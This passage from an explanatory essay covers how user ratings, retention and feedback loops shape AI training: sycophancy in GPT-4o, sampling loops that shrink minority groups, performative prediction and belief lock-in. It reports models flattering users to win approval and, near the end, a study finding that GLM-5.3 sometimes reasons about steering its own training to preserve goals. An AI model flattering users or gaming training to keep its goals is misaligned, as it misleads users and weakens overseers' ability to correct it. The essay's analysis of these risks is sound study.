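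That preference model had been trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it didn't favor these answers, though users apparently liked them. This fits OpenAI's account of a primary reward that limited sycophancy until other signals weakened that reward's influence. But the preference model didn't penalize the answers either, so a model that already gave them would keep doing so.

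### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", with fewer unnecessary emojis. Platformer reports that OpenAI's decision to cut off access to the older models immediately set off a huge backlash. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In a Reddit discussion, one user told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as a success. The user said the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

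These users had talked to GPT-4o for months, knew what they liked about it, and had lost it without warning, so it would be unfair to treat them simply as victims of flattery. Most people who enjoy a warm chatbot don't become delusional. OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, and people who ask for a model back after a year of using it are expressing that kind of satisfaction.

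However, a bond with a chatbot can affect a person's judgement of it. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations showing strong attachment were more likely to have the potential for disempowerment and to show that it had happened. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to people's health or well-being. But these are average results, and they don't show that the companionship was worth nothing to a particular user.

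GPT-5 was both less warm and less ready to agree than the model it replaced, so the backlash doesn't show which quality people missed. If they mainly missed the warmth, OpenAI could have kept that. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the friendly tone was not what distorted people's judgement, at least over a single exchange.

### Is it paternalism to overrule a rating?

Adults are entitled to prefer comfort to criticism, take bad advice and let someone else make their decisions. A company that discounts their ratings because it thinks it knows better is treating them like children, and it has commercial interests of its own. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they argue that an AI which substitutes its own values for the user's is disempowering, however good its intentions. Their argument could also apply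 to a company that substitutes its values for its users' when it trains an AI.

The objection holds for many requests. Someone who wants a pep talk before a job interview should get one, and doesn't need a balanced list of their weaknesses. The objection is much weaker when people don't know they are being flattered. Participants in the experiments often called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest, and they described the critical one that way at about the same rate. They thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so a developer that trains the flattery away is giving them what they asked for, even though their ratings would have rewarded the flattery.

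Someone may be happy to accept the risk of an adoring chatbot, but if their thumbs-up changes the shared weights, it also affects people in the middle of a breakdown. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. A setting would suit this kind of preference better because it affects only the person who chose it. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let users pick from several default personalities.

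Letting the model infer each user's taste from their reactions is riskier than letting users select a personality. The simulated therapy chatbot identified the people it could exploit this way, and OpenAI has seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Users may not notice that their chatbot has gradually learned to agree with them, whereas they know when they have selected a warm personality.

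A fairer standard than the immediate rating is whether the person would still approve after learning what the answer left out and seeing its consequences. The pep talk would usually pass, but the drafted message that its sender regretted would not. Many of GPT-4o's defenders could reasonably say that their companion passed, and a developer would need better evidence than a general distaste for chatbot friendships to tell them otherwise. The standard fails for people who believe in a conspiracy against them, because they would still approve of the answers on reflection. Somebody has to check the facts in those answers even when the user approves.

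Users also helped to expose the April failure. People in the A/B test liked the new version, but OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals that convinced it, within two days of the full release, that something was wrong. These reactions don't conflict much, because a rating usually concerns one answer, and one flattering answer can be pleasant. A complaint can be about a pattern that becomes obvious only after repeated compliments, or after seeing the same compliment in someone else's conversation. Such complaints are a good reason to stop a release and investigate, even though high ratings are not enough to approve one.

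### What developers say about engagement

After its promise about long-term satisfaction, OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In December 2025 a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable.

In a "code red" memo to staff that same month, with Google catching up, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thinks the company has dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and can now enjoy the benefits. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took the memo to mean that OpenAI would chase engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. The quoted passages don't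 establish that, and a company could use feedback better by filtering it or trusting it only on some subjects. But LM Arena ranks models by which answer visitors prefer on the spot, so a top ranking is a poor measure of long-term satisfaction.

Researchers at other developers have described the problem similarly. At Meta, Han and colleagues advised against approving a release based on heart reactions alone. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues want training to account for long-term outcomes and suggest that assistants occasionally check in with users. These are researchers' recommendations, not company promises to give up some engagement. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem, because flattery brings people back. They want regulators to consider requiring sycophancy tests before release.

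Any promise about long-term satisfaction also depends on how a company measures it. Return visits are the easiest measure, and the April update would have passed by that measure because users were more likely to come back to HH every day. Participants flattered in the experiments were also more willing to use the chatbot again. A count of daily users includes both people who return because the product serves them well and people who return because they find it hard to leave.

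A developer could instead ask people a week or a month later whether the advice had helped, or whether they would send the same message again. Far fewer people would answer than click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who did might not be typical. The delay would be too long for a system like Cursor's, which retrains every few hours, but it would give people time to find out whether advice about a marriage or a medical worry was good.

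## Whose requests are counted

Ratings, corrections and follow-up surveys nearly all come from people who are still using the system. A non-native speaker of English whose voice assistant keeps mishearing them will probably give up on it, and their failed requests will then stop appearing in the log. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023). The loop can be hard to detect because the developer gets data only from the people who stayed, and average accuracy among them may well be rising.

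### Equal arrivals, unequal groups

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the loop with a simple model. For each group of users,

users next round = (users now × share who stay) + new arrivals

The share of a group's users who stay depends on how many errors the system makes for that group. Suppose groups A and B each gain 100 new users a round, and the system keeps 90% of A and 60% of B. A group stops growing when as many people leave as arrive. Group A settles at 1,000 users, because 10% of 1,000 is 100, and group B settles at 250, because 40% of 250 is 100.

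| Round | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 190 | 160 | 46% |
| 5 | 469 | 238 | 34% |
| 10 | 686 | 249 | 27% |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |

Equal numbers of people from each group tried the system, but the log is split 80/20 before any retraining.

Retraining then widens the gap. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and in this log a one-point improvement for A counts as much as a four-point improvement for B. A change that lowers A's error by one point and raises B's by three therefore reduces the average, so training will favour it. If such changes moved retention to 92% for A and 50% for B, the groups would settle at 1,250 and 200, an 86/14 split, and B would count for even less in the next round.

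Even a system that starts out treating both groups equally can end up serving only one. In one of the paper's examples, a system has to choose one number for all users, half of whom want −1 and half of whom want 1. The error is the squared distance from what a user wants, and retention falls exponentially as the error grows. Choosing 0 serves both groups equally. But if chance lifts one group's share to 51%, the choice that is best on average moves slightly towards that group, more of its members stay, and its share settles at about 51.2%. That moves the choice again, the share goes to 51.4%, and this continues until the system serves only that group.

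The balance would hold if people were less quick to leave over errors, or if the system could give each group its own answer. A large language model often can, since it can get better at Burmese without getting worse at English, so the effect is probably weaker there. But a default tone or answer length still applies to everyone, and money for new training examples is limited. The mathematical model also assumes that arrivals stay constant, which may overstate how many people join group B, because those who gave up on a product may discourage their friends from trying it.

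### A remedy that needs no group labels

Hashimoto and colleagues tested a remedy on a keyboard that suggests the next word. They trained simple word predictors on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five proportions. For each mixture, they trained one predictor to minimise average error and another with their remedy. 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the ten keyboards. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the keyboard.

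For tweets in African-American English, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would keep using the keyboard from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. In the retention model, that second increase doubles a group's stable size from 333 to 667 users for every 100 arrivals.

Those long-run numbers are simulated, since a live experiment would have cost too much. The workers only stated an intention to stay, and the researchers chose which dialect each of them typed, so it may not have been one they use. Still, the satisfaction ratings came from people. Judging by their comments, the workers seemed to value a correctly completed slang word more than a correctly completed common one, a difference the training objective didn't include.

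The remedy changes what training minimises. Instead of the average error, it minimises

average of (error − threshold)²

where any example with an error below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose 80 examples from group A have an error of 0.5, 20 from group B have an error of 2.0, and the threshold is 0.4. An example's influence on training is proportional to how far its error exceeds the threshold, which is 0.1 for A and 1.6 for B. All of A's examples together have an influence of 8 and all of B's have 32, so the group with a fifth of the data gets four-fifths of the influence. Nobody has to know who belongs to which group. The developer only has to decide how small a group to protect, and the paper proves an upper limit on the average error of any group at least that large.

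In a simulation, ordinary training usually lost its accuracy on the smaller group after about round 300, while the remedy kept accuracy at about 80%.

High error can come from neglecting a group of people, but it can also come from gibberish or from someone deliberately feeding the system bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown minorities and resist such data. They also consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or university admissions. Error is harder to calculate for a chatbot than for a system that predicts the next word of a tweet, because the tweet contains the correct word, while a chat log seldom contains the correct answer.

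Extra weight also cannot help people who have already left, because they supply no new examples. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, argue that fixing the balance one round at a time is short-sighted. They propose planning updates many rounds ahead so that every group keeps using the system. They add that equal shares are not enough, since two groups can shrink to nothing at the same rate. Their method did better than the alternatives, but the tests used only simulated users, and the method depends on an estimate of how people decide to leave.

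### Fairness rules that widen the split

A developer that does know its users' groups could impose a fairness rule instead. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied what several common rules do to the groups over time. They used the same model of arrivals and departures, and their formula for the long-run ratio of A to B gives the 80/20 split directly:

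(A's arrivals ÷ B's arrivals) × (share of B leaving ÷ share of A leaving) = (100 ÷ 100) × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 4

The paper's system gives each person a score and accepts everyone above a cutoff. If each of the two groups had the cutoff that suited it best, the size of one group wouldn't affect the errors made for the other. Three common fairness rules link the cutoffs by requiring both groups to have the same cutoff, the same share of people accepted, or the same rate of wrong acceptances. The system then picks the linked pair with the lowest average error, which favours whichever group supplies more of the data. If errors drive people away, the other group shrinks and the cutoffs move further from what would suit it. In the simulations, one group came to dominate under all three rules, sometimes even when the other had more arrivals.

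A rule that equalised the error rate itself kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals, but only because people left in response to errors. Loan applicants may leave because the lender rejected them, whether or not the rejection was a mistake, and that would require a different rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalise whatever drives people out. Equalising error can also be undesirable if the developer does it by making the system worse for the group it served well.

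A chatbot developer could easily equalise the wrong measure across languages. Suppose its assistant refuses 3% of requests in both English and Burmese, but gets 10% of its English answers and 40% of its Burmese answers wrong. Burmese speakers leave because of the errors, even though the refusal rates look fair.

### When people stop asking

People can also give up on one task while still using the system for others. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to fill in a tax form and it fails 900 of them. If 80% of those 900 never try again, only 180 ask again. Adding the 100 people it helped gives 280 requests next time. The log shows a 72% fall, which looks like falling interest. The 720 missing requests are unobserved demand, meaning needs that never reach the log because people gave up, left, opted out or never used the system.

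The number of failures also falls. If the assistant still fails 90% of the time, failures drop from 900 to 252, so a developer who ranks tasks by failure count will move this one down the list even though the assistant is no better at it.

Even the failure rate can appear to improve when the model hasn't changed. Perhaps the 100 people the model helped had simple forms and keep succeeding, while the 180 who try again still fail 90% of the time. That gives 162 failures in 280 requests, a rate of 58% instead of 90%.

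A developer can sometimes detect that failures are driving users away by following people instead of counting requests. If nearly everyone who succeeded comes back but only a fifth of those who failed do, the failures are probably why the others left. The comparison with successful users matters because some tasks come up only once, and people with those tasks wouldn't have returned anyway. Without such a check, a low or falling count is a poor reason to drop a task or a language from the training plan.

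### What the usage figures leave out

OpenAI publishes statistics on a monthly sample of a million ChatGPT requests from adults with individual accounts. A language model sorts the requests by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the latest release.

| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
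| Writing and editing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else, including looking things up and chatting | 24.3% | 37.1% |

The share of requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. The share sent by people aged 65 and over tripled, but only to 2.7%, far below their share of the adult population.

In the table, the share of requests for help with code fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing interest in such help. The sample excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Some programmers have presumably moved to tools outside the sample. The number of coding requests would also have risen, despite their smaller share, if total requests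 more than tripled.

Claude's log is very different: Sharma and colleagues found that software development was by far the most common use. Each company sees demand from the people its product already attracts. Outsiders struggle to correct for this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a handful of labs hold most of the data, and public collections of chats lean towards casual use.

People's requests can also differ from what they think matters most. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. But surveyed scientists rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.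 They may prefer to do their own thinking, or they may have found Claude unhelpful with it. The session counts don't show which, and a developer who trained only on the sessions would keep improving data analysis.

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. India has the most weekly users, an OpenAI executive said in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts images and other media at 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, so a training plan based on the world average would give media too little weight for users in those two countries.

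The smallest groups are missing from these figures. OpenAI's list of fastest-growing languages, headed by Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, covers only languages with at least a million active users, and its country rankings omit places with too little data. OpenAI also reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but this excludes anyone who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and a developer looking for unmet needs would want to hear from those people.

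### Chats that stay out of training

Many requests that reach a developer never enter training. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on chats from individual accounts, but if a user opts out, it doesn't train on their new conversations. It doesn't train on Temporary Chats. It also doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Team, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, which other companies use to build on its models, unless the customer opts in.

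A lawyer whose firm pays for ChatGPT Enterprise contributes no training data during the working day but may contribute recipe questions from a personal account in the evening. A model trained on this data would learn more from the lawyer about cooking than about contracts. People who opt out of training or use Temporary Chat may also ask about different subjects than other users do, such as illness or debt. OpenAI's usage statistics can't show whether this is so, because they exclude people who opted out.

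These exclusions protect people's privacy and companies' secrets, and a developer shouldn't weaken them just to get a more representative sample. It can instead pay lawyers to write realistic test cases, or ask business customers to share selected examples.

### Looking for the missing requests

A developer could look beyond the log by starting from a list of what people do all day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes data on work requests from nearly 100 countries, sorted into 165 activities using categories from a US government database of occupations. The developer could compare each activity's share of requests with the time people spend on it, then have practitioners write test requests for activities that take up many hours but rarely appear in the log. Some activities, such as plastering, will be rare in the log because a chatbot is of little use for them.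 Others may be tasks that people tried once and abandoned. The public data is too coarse to reveal every gap, because OpenAI groups rare activities under "Other" to protect privacy.

Surveys can reach the many people who appear in no log. The OECD estimates from web traffic that, on average across the countries in an intergovernmental partnership on AI, 28% of people used an AI chatbot in January 2026, up from about 18% a year earlier. The estimate leaves out AI built into other products, but it still suggests that most people don't use a chatbot.

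Before Anthropic (2026) launched a survey in April, it could not see Claude's impact outside user sessions. Anthropic's earlier *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews from 159 countries in 70 languages, but the people invited were Claude users. A million more interviews recruited the same way would still miss people who tried Claude once and left. To reach them, a developer has to recruit outside its own product, by phone for instance, and ask what they tried and what went wrong. People are not very good at predicting what they would use, so their answers are better for choosing what to test than for deciding what to build.

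Small groups of users need a minimum number of examples, whatever their share of the log. OpenAI's statistics originally used 100,000 messages a month. A language with 0.1% of the traffic would have about 100 messages in such a sample, and if ten failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. With 1,000 messages and the same proportion of failures, the range would narrow to 8% to 12%. A developer could therefore test at least 1,000 requests in every language it claims to support, then weight the results by traffic when it reports an overall average. A similar minimum for training examples would keep a small language in the training data even as its speakers stop using the system.

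Minimums only help groups that a developer has thought to list, such as speakers of a language. The remedy from the keyboard experiment could help groups that nobody listed. Minimums can also conflict with privacy rules like the one that kept groups of fewer than 1,000 users out of Clio's results. For a group that small, paying speakers to write and judge requests is better than searching their private chats.

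Abandoned tasks are easy to check again. A developer can keep a list of tasks where many attempts failed and requests then dropped, write a fixed set of test requests for each, and run them on every new checkpoint. Old failures may disappear even if no one worked on them. Newer models failed far less often on the old ChatGPT prompts that Potts and Sudhof reused.

If the tax form now works, the developer also has to tell people. Otherwise, the 720 who gave up have no reason to try again, and an A/B test of the repaired feature would mostly reach the people who had kept asking. The test would greatly understate the repair's value, and the developer might drop the feature because demand seems low.

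## How a model changes the demand it learns from

The people who keep using a product change as well. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening may come to prefer it to ringing a friend, and the next version then trains on requests that the last version helped create. Computer scientists call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the data its developer will use to train the successor. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest road home after a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that they jam the road, and the prediction turns out wrong. A bank's model can instead help make its own prediction come true. If it rates a customer as risky, the bank may charge more interest, which makes the customer more likely to default.

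### When retraining settles

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining the model, which changes the data again. This cycle stops at a stable point, where retraining a model on the data it produces gives the same model back. No other model would fit that data better, but another model might do better on the data it would itself produce. Neither comparison measures whether users are better off.

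Retraining is sure to reach a stable point if people respond weakly and smoothly to changes in the model. The standard condition is that ρ is below 1, where

ρ = (how far the data move when the model changes × how strongly training responds to the data) ÷ how sharply curved the training objective is

Each round shrinks the gap between any two starting models to at most ρ times its previous size. If ρ is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original gap remains after ten rounds.

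Abrupt responses to a model's predictions can keep retraining from settling. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, repeat an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half, and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 leads to the outcome 1. The next model, trained on that outcome, predicts 1 and leads to the outcome 0, so the predictions alternate forever. Something similar can happen in a school that gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

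Farina and Perdomo prove that a developer can always stabilise the loop by choosing at random among successive versions, provided a suitable learning method produced them. In the example, training on all the outcomes so far instead of only the latest is enough to make the predictions converge on one half. Their *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) greatly reduces the number of releases needed. That number still grows with the number of adjustable weights, so the guarantee is only theoretical for a language model with billions of them.

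### The part of demand the model didn't create

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences its data. One of his examples is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which is a stable signal because the model has no effect on it. It also depends on the prediction, since the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If *s* is the stable signal and *f* the current prediction, the average outcome is

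*a* × *s* + *b* × *f*

where *a* is the strength of the signal and *b* is the model's influence. The developer trains the next version to minimise squared error plus a penalty of *d* times the squared prediction, which is known as regularisation and discourages large predictions. The best prediction is then the average outcome divided by 1 + *d*:

next *f* = (*a* × *s* + *b* × *f*) ÷ (1 + *d*)

If *b* is positive and smaller than 1 + *d*, the prediction settles at *a* × *s* ÷ (1 + *d* − *b*) with repeated retraining, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that value by *b* ÷ (1 + *d*). The table shows predictions as multiples of *s*, with *a* = 0.2 and a first model that predicts zero.

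| Influence *b* | Penalty *d* | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 5.19 | 37.3 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

In the first row the predictions end up exactly right, since people watch for the predicted 2*s*, but 1.8*s* of that comes from the model's influence and only 0.2*s* from the signal. In the last row the penalty stops the runaway but makes the predictions less accurate, since the model predicts 0.67*s* while people watch for 1*s*.

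The model can still end up ranking videos correctly when its first predictions are wrong. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and video B only 0.5, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 3 for B. With the feedback strength *b* at 0.9 and no penalty, A overtakes B after 14 rounds. With *b* at 1.2 and no penalty, B's lead keeps growing forever. Adding a penalty of 0.5 puts A in front after 11 rounds. So, contrary to the usual fears, a strong feedback loop need not grow without limit or preserve the first model's mistakes.

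Hardt also shows how a developer could measure its own influence. In the first row, the prediction rises by 0.2 in the first round and 0.18 in the second. The second change divided by the first is 0.9, which is *b*. This method works only if the signal and the influence stay constant, and people's wishes often change. In a 13-week study for *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with changing preferences, 160 people rated six related preferences before and after a planned life event. After 17.5% of the events, at least two preferences had changed by three points or more on a seven-point scale. A developer who saw such a change in the log could easily mistake it for an effect of the latest release.

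### A stable signal can be a bad one

In the formula, *s* is whatever part of people's reactions the model doesn't affect. It need not be quality, and it could include a liking for flattery. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk to assistants with assigned opinions. The participants consistently preferred assistants that agreed with them, and found those assistants more trustworthy and competent. If people already have this preference before they use the model, retraining converges towards it. If the signal is seven parts usefulness and three parts flattery, the settled model has the same proportions for any values of *a*, *b* and *d* that let it settle. This is an inference from the formula, and Hardt doesn't prove or test it. It implies that a developer can't expect more rounds of retraining to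 remove sycophancy that users reward.

The ranking can also be wrong if a model influences some kinds of demand more than others. For example, the signal might be 0.2 for help with spreadsheets and 0.1 for companionship, but using the product might increase people's appetite for companionship much more (*b* = 0.9, against 0.5 for spreadsheets). Without a penalty, spreadsheets settle at 0.4 and companionship at 1.0, so companionship ranks higher in the log even though independent demand for it is weaker. A penalty of 0.5 happens to restore the order in this case, with 0.20 for spreadsheets and 0.17 for companionship. Hardt's equations allow for this uneven influence, and he notes that the settled model may then not point in the direction of the signal.

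The kind of penalty matters too. Hardt's pulls predictions towards zero, while the one Meta used when it trained its chatbot on hearts held the model near its starting point. In the same algebra, a penalty for moving away from the *previous* version can't stop a runaway. With *b* at 1.2 and *d* at 0.5, it only slows the growth in distance from 20% a round to 13%. A penalty for moving away from one fixed original model does stop it, but the original's predictions then count two and a half times as much as the signal (0.5 against 0.2). If a company retrains every few hours and compares each version only with the last one, its model could drift a long way in small steps.

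### When training exaggerates its data

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If every new training set is 20% fresh human text and 80% output from the latest model, the error shrinks by a fifth each round, to about 11% of its original size after ten. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the error shrinks far more slowly, and halving it eventually takes 32 times as many total rounds as have already been completed. Both results assume that each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data.

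Real models often exaggerate imbalances in their training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a system that labels people and activities in photographs. They added 5,000 images each round, of which the current model labelled 4,000 and humans labelled the rest. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the model labelled 97% of the people as women after 16 rounds, and 95% when humans labelled half of the new images. For activities with mostly men, the share labelled as men also grew. However, the first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled 90% of the people in the mostly female activities as women, so most of the exaggeration came from ordinary training and the loop added the rest.

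Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total bias stays below

(all new examples ÷ new human examples) × the bias that one round of training adds

When one label in five comes from a human, the limit on the bias is five times the bias from a single round. In the photograph test, a single round added 20 points, so the limit was 100 points, which is too high to be informative. In another test, where half the images were of dogs, training added little bias, and the share labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds.

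The difference depends largely on whether a model copies proportions or picks the most likely answer. If two thirds of the healthcare workers in a dataset are nurses and the photographs give no other clue, a model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse. A model that samples labels in proportion will label two thirds of them nurses, so the share of nurses stays about the same in the next dataset. The researchers found the same pattern with a small language model that completed sentences. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most likely text.

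Training a chatbot for approval is probably closer to picking the most likely answer. If 60% of users prefer bullet points and their requests don't reveal which users do, giving everyone bullet points scores highest. The next log then contains hardly any plain paragraphs for the other 40% to approve of. Deliberately varying some answers would continue to provide evidence of what those users prefer.

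### Does using an assistant change what people want?

The best recent evidence that a model changes the demand it learns from comes from a randomised trial run with OpenAI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report on 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would discuss them with a human, and they could say yes to both.

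| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group used ChatGPT just as regularly and hardly changed, so having personal conversations seems to have made people want more of them. However, the groups' willingness to choose AI already differed by 11 points at the start, a large gap for random assignment. The shift remained after the researchers adjusted for this gap. The answers were self-reported, and nobody checked whom the participants turned to afterwards. At the end, people were still more than twice as likely to choose a human.

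Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, which give weaker support than their headline figures suggest. Participants talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI in future, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. But the group sizes imply that about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted the AI to begin with, so most of the difference came from people who came to prefer a human after talking to one. Preferences changed in both directions, which suggests that an assistant could also increase demand for human company. Shi and colleagues propose that assistants encourage users to contact other people when a conversation turns emotional.

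In the month-long trial, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to prefer AI at the end, even after adjusting for their preference at the start. This is a correlation, and the chatbot's warmth may not have caused the preference, because people who open up also draw out more sympathy. If the effect is real, a developer that rewards warmth will get more requests for warmth and will see them as proof that rewarding it was right.

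Personalisation may matter less than repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they related to it came mainly from repeated exposure and also appeared with the unpersonalised version. Personalisation still affected how people sought advice and shared information. A developer therefore can't avoid changing its users just by leaving out memory.

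A changed preference may be harmless. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support higher than they had expected to, and they may have learned something true about it. The campaign to bring back GPT-4o also expressed a demand that the product had created, since nobody could have missed that personality before OpenAI released it. But demand that a product creates isn't independent evidence that the developer was right to build it that way. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will carry over into later ones by default, and users' habits are one plausible reason.

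### Could false beliefs become locked in?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a loop in which people's beliefs shape a model that repeats those beliefs to them. Each person treats the model's answer as an independent opinion, although it partly reflects their own, and so grows more confident. The model then learns from this confidence, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

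In their mathematical version, the group becomes certain of something false when

number of users × the model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief the same weight as one's own. With 100 users, anything above 0.1 for both kinds of trust is enough. That sounds alarmingly low, but it lets the model's total trust grow with the number of users. If the model instead gave all 100 users together the weight of one opinion, its trust in each would be 0.01. Lock-in would then require people to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues themselves note that people tend to place less trust in each member of a larger group.

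The lock-in result resembles Hardt's because in both, feedback that amplifies itself can overwhelm the evidence that doesn't depend on the deployed model. Hardt adds a penalty that keeps the amplification below the threshold, while nothing in the lock-in model stops confidence from building. In practice, fact-checking and skills that an AI learns from something other than people's opinions would work against lock-in.

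There is much less empirical evidence than theory. In one simulation, 100 copies of a small language model consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views, and they converged on extreme positions on all four topics tested. The researchers had told the copies to trust the authority, and the copies received no new facts.

The researchers also studied about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave free access to ChatGPT models, measuring how varied users' messages about morality, politics and religion were. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call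 the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. The findings justify further study but don't establish that chatbots are narrowing what people think.

Developers could test whether a model changes what its users want more thoroughly than anyone else could. An ordinary A/B test is too short to show such a change, but a developer could keep a small random group on an older version for several months and compare its requests with those of users on the new version. If requests for companionship grow only among users of the new version, the new version is probably the cause. The developer should then discount that growth when deciding what to train next.

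### Models that reason about their own training

Some models now reason about how training will change them, whereas the account so far treats the model as passive. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research describe transcripts from standard behavioural tests of the language model GLM-5.3. Occasionally, the model reasoned unprompted that a bad action now might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training doesn't change those goals. Højmark and Newman observed this reasoning in tests, not in training on users' reactions, and their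 findings don't show that GLM-5.3 has steered its own development. Their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has seen such reasoning become so elaborate in one of its own models that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. If a model chose its answers to users partly for their effect on its next update, that choice would shape the reactions in the log, and a developer reading only the reactions couldn't tell. Højmark and Newman therefore want developers to search for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model.

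## How attackers and organised groups can steer the signal

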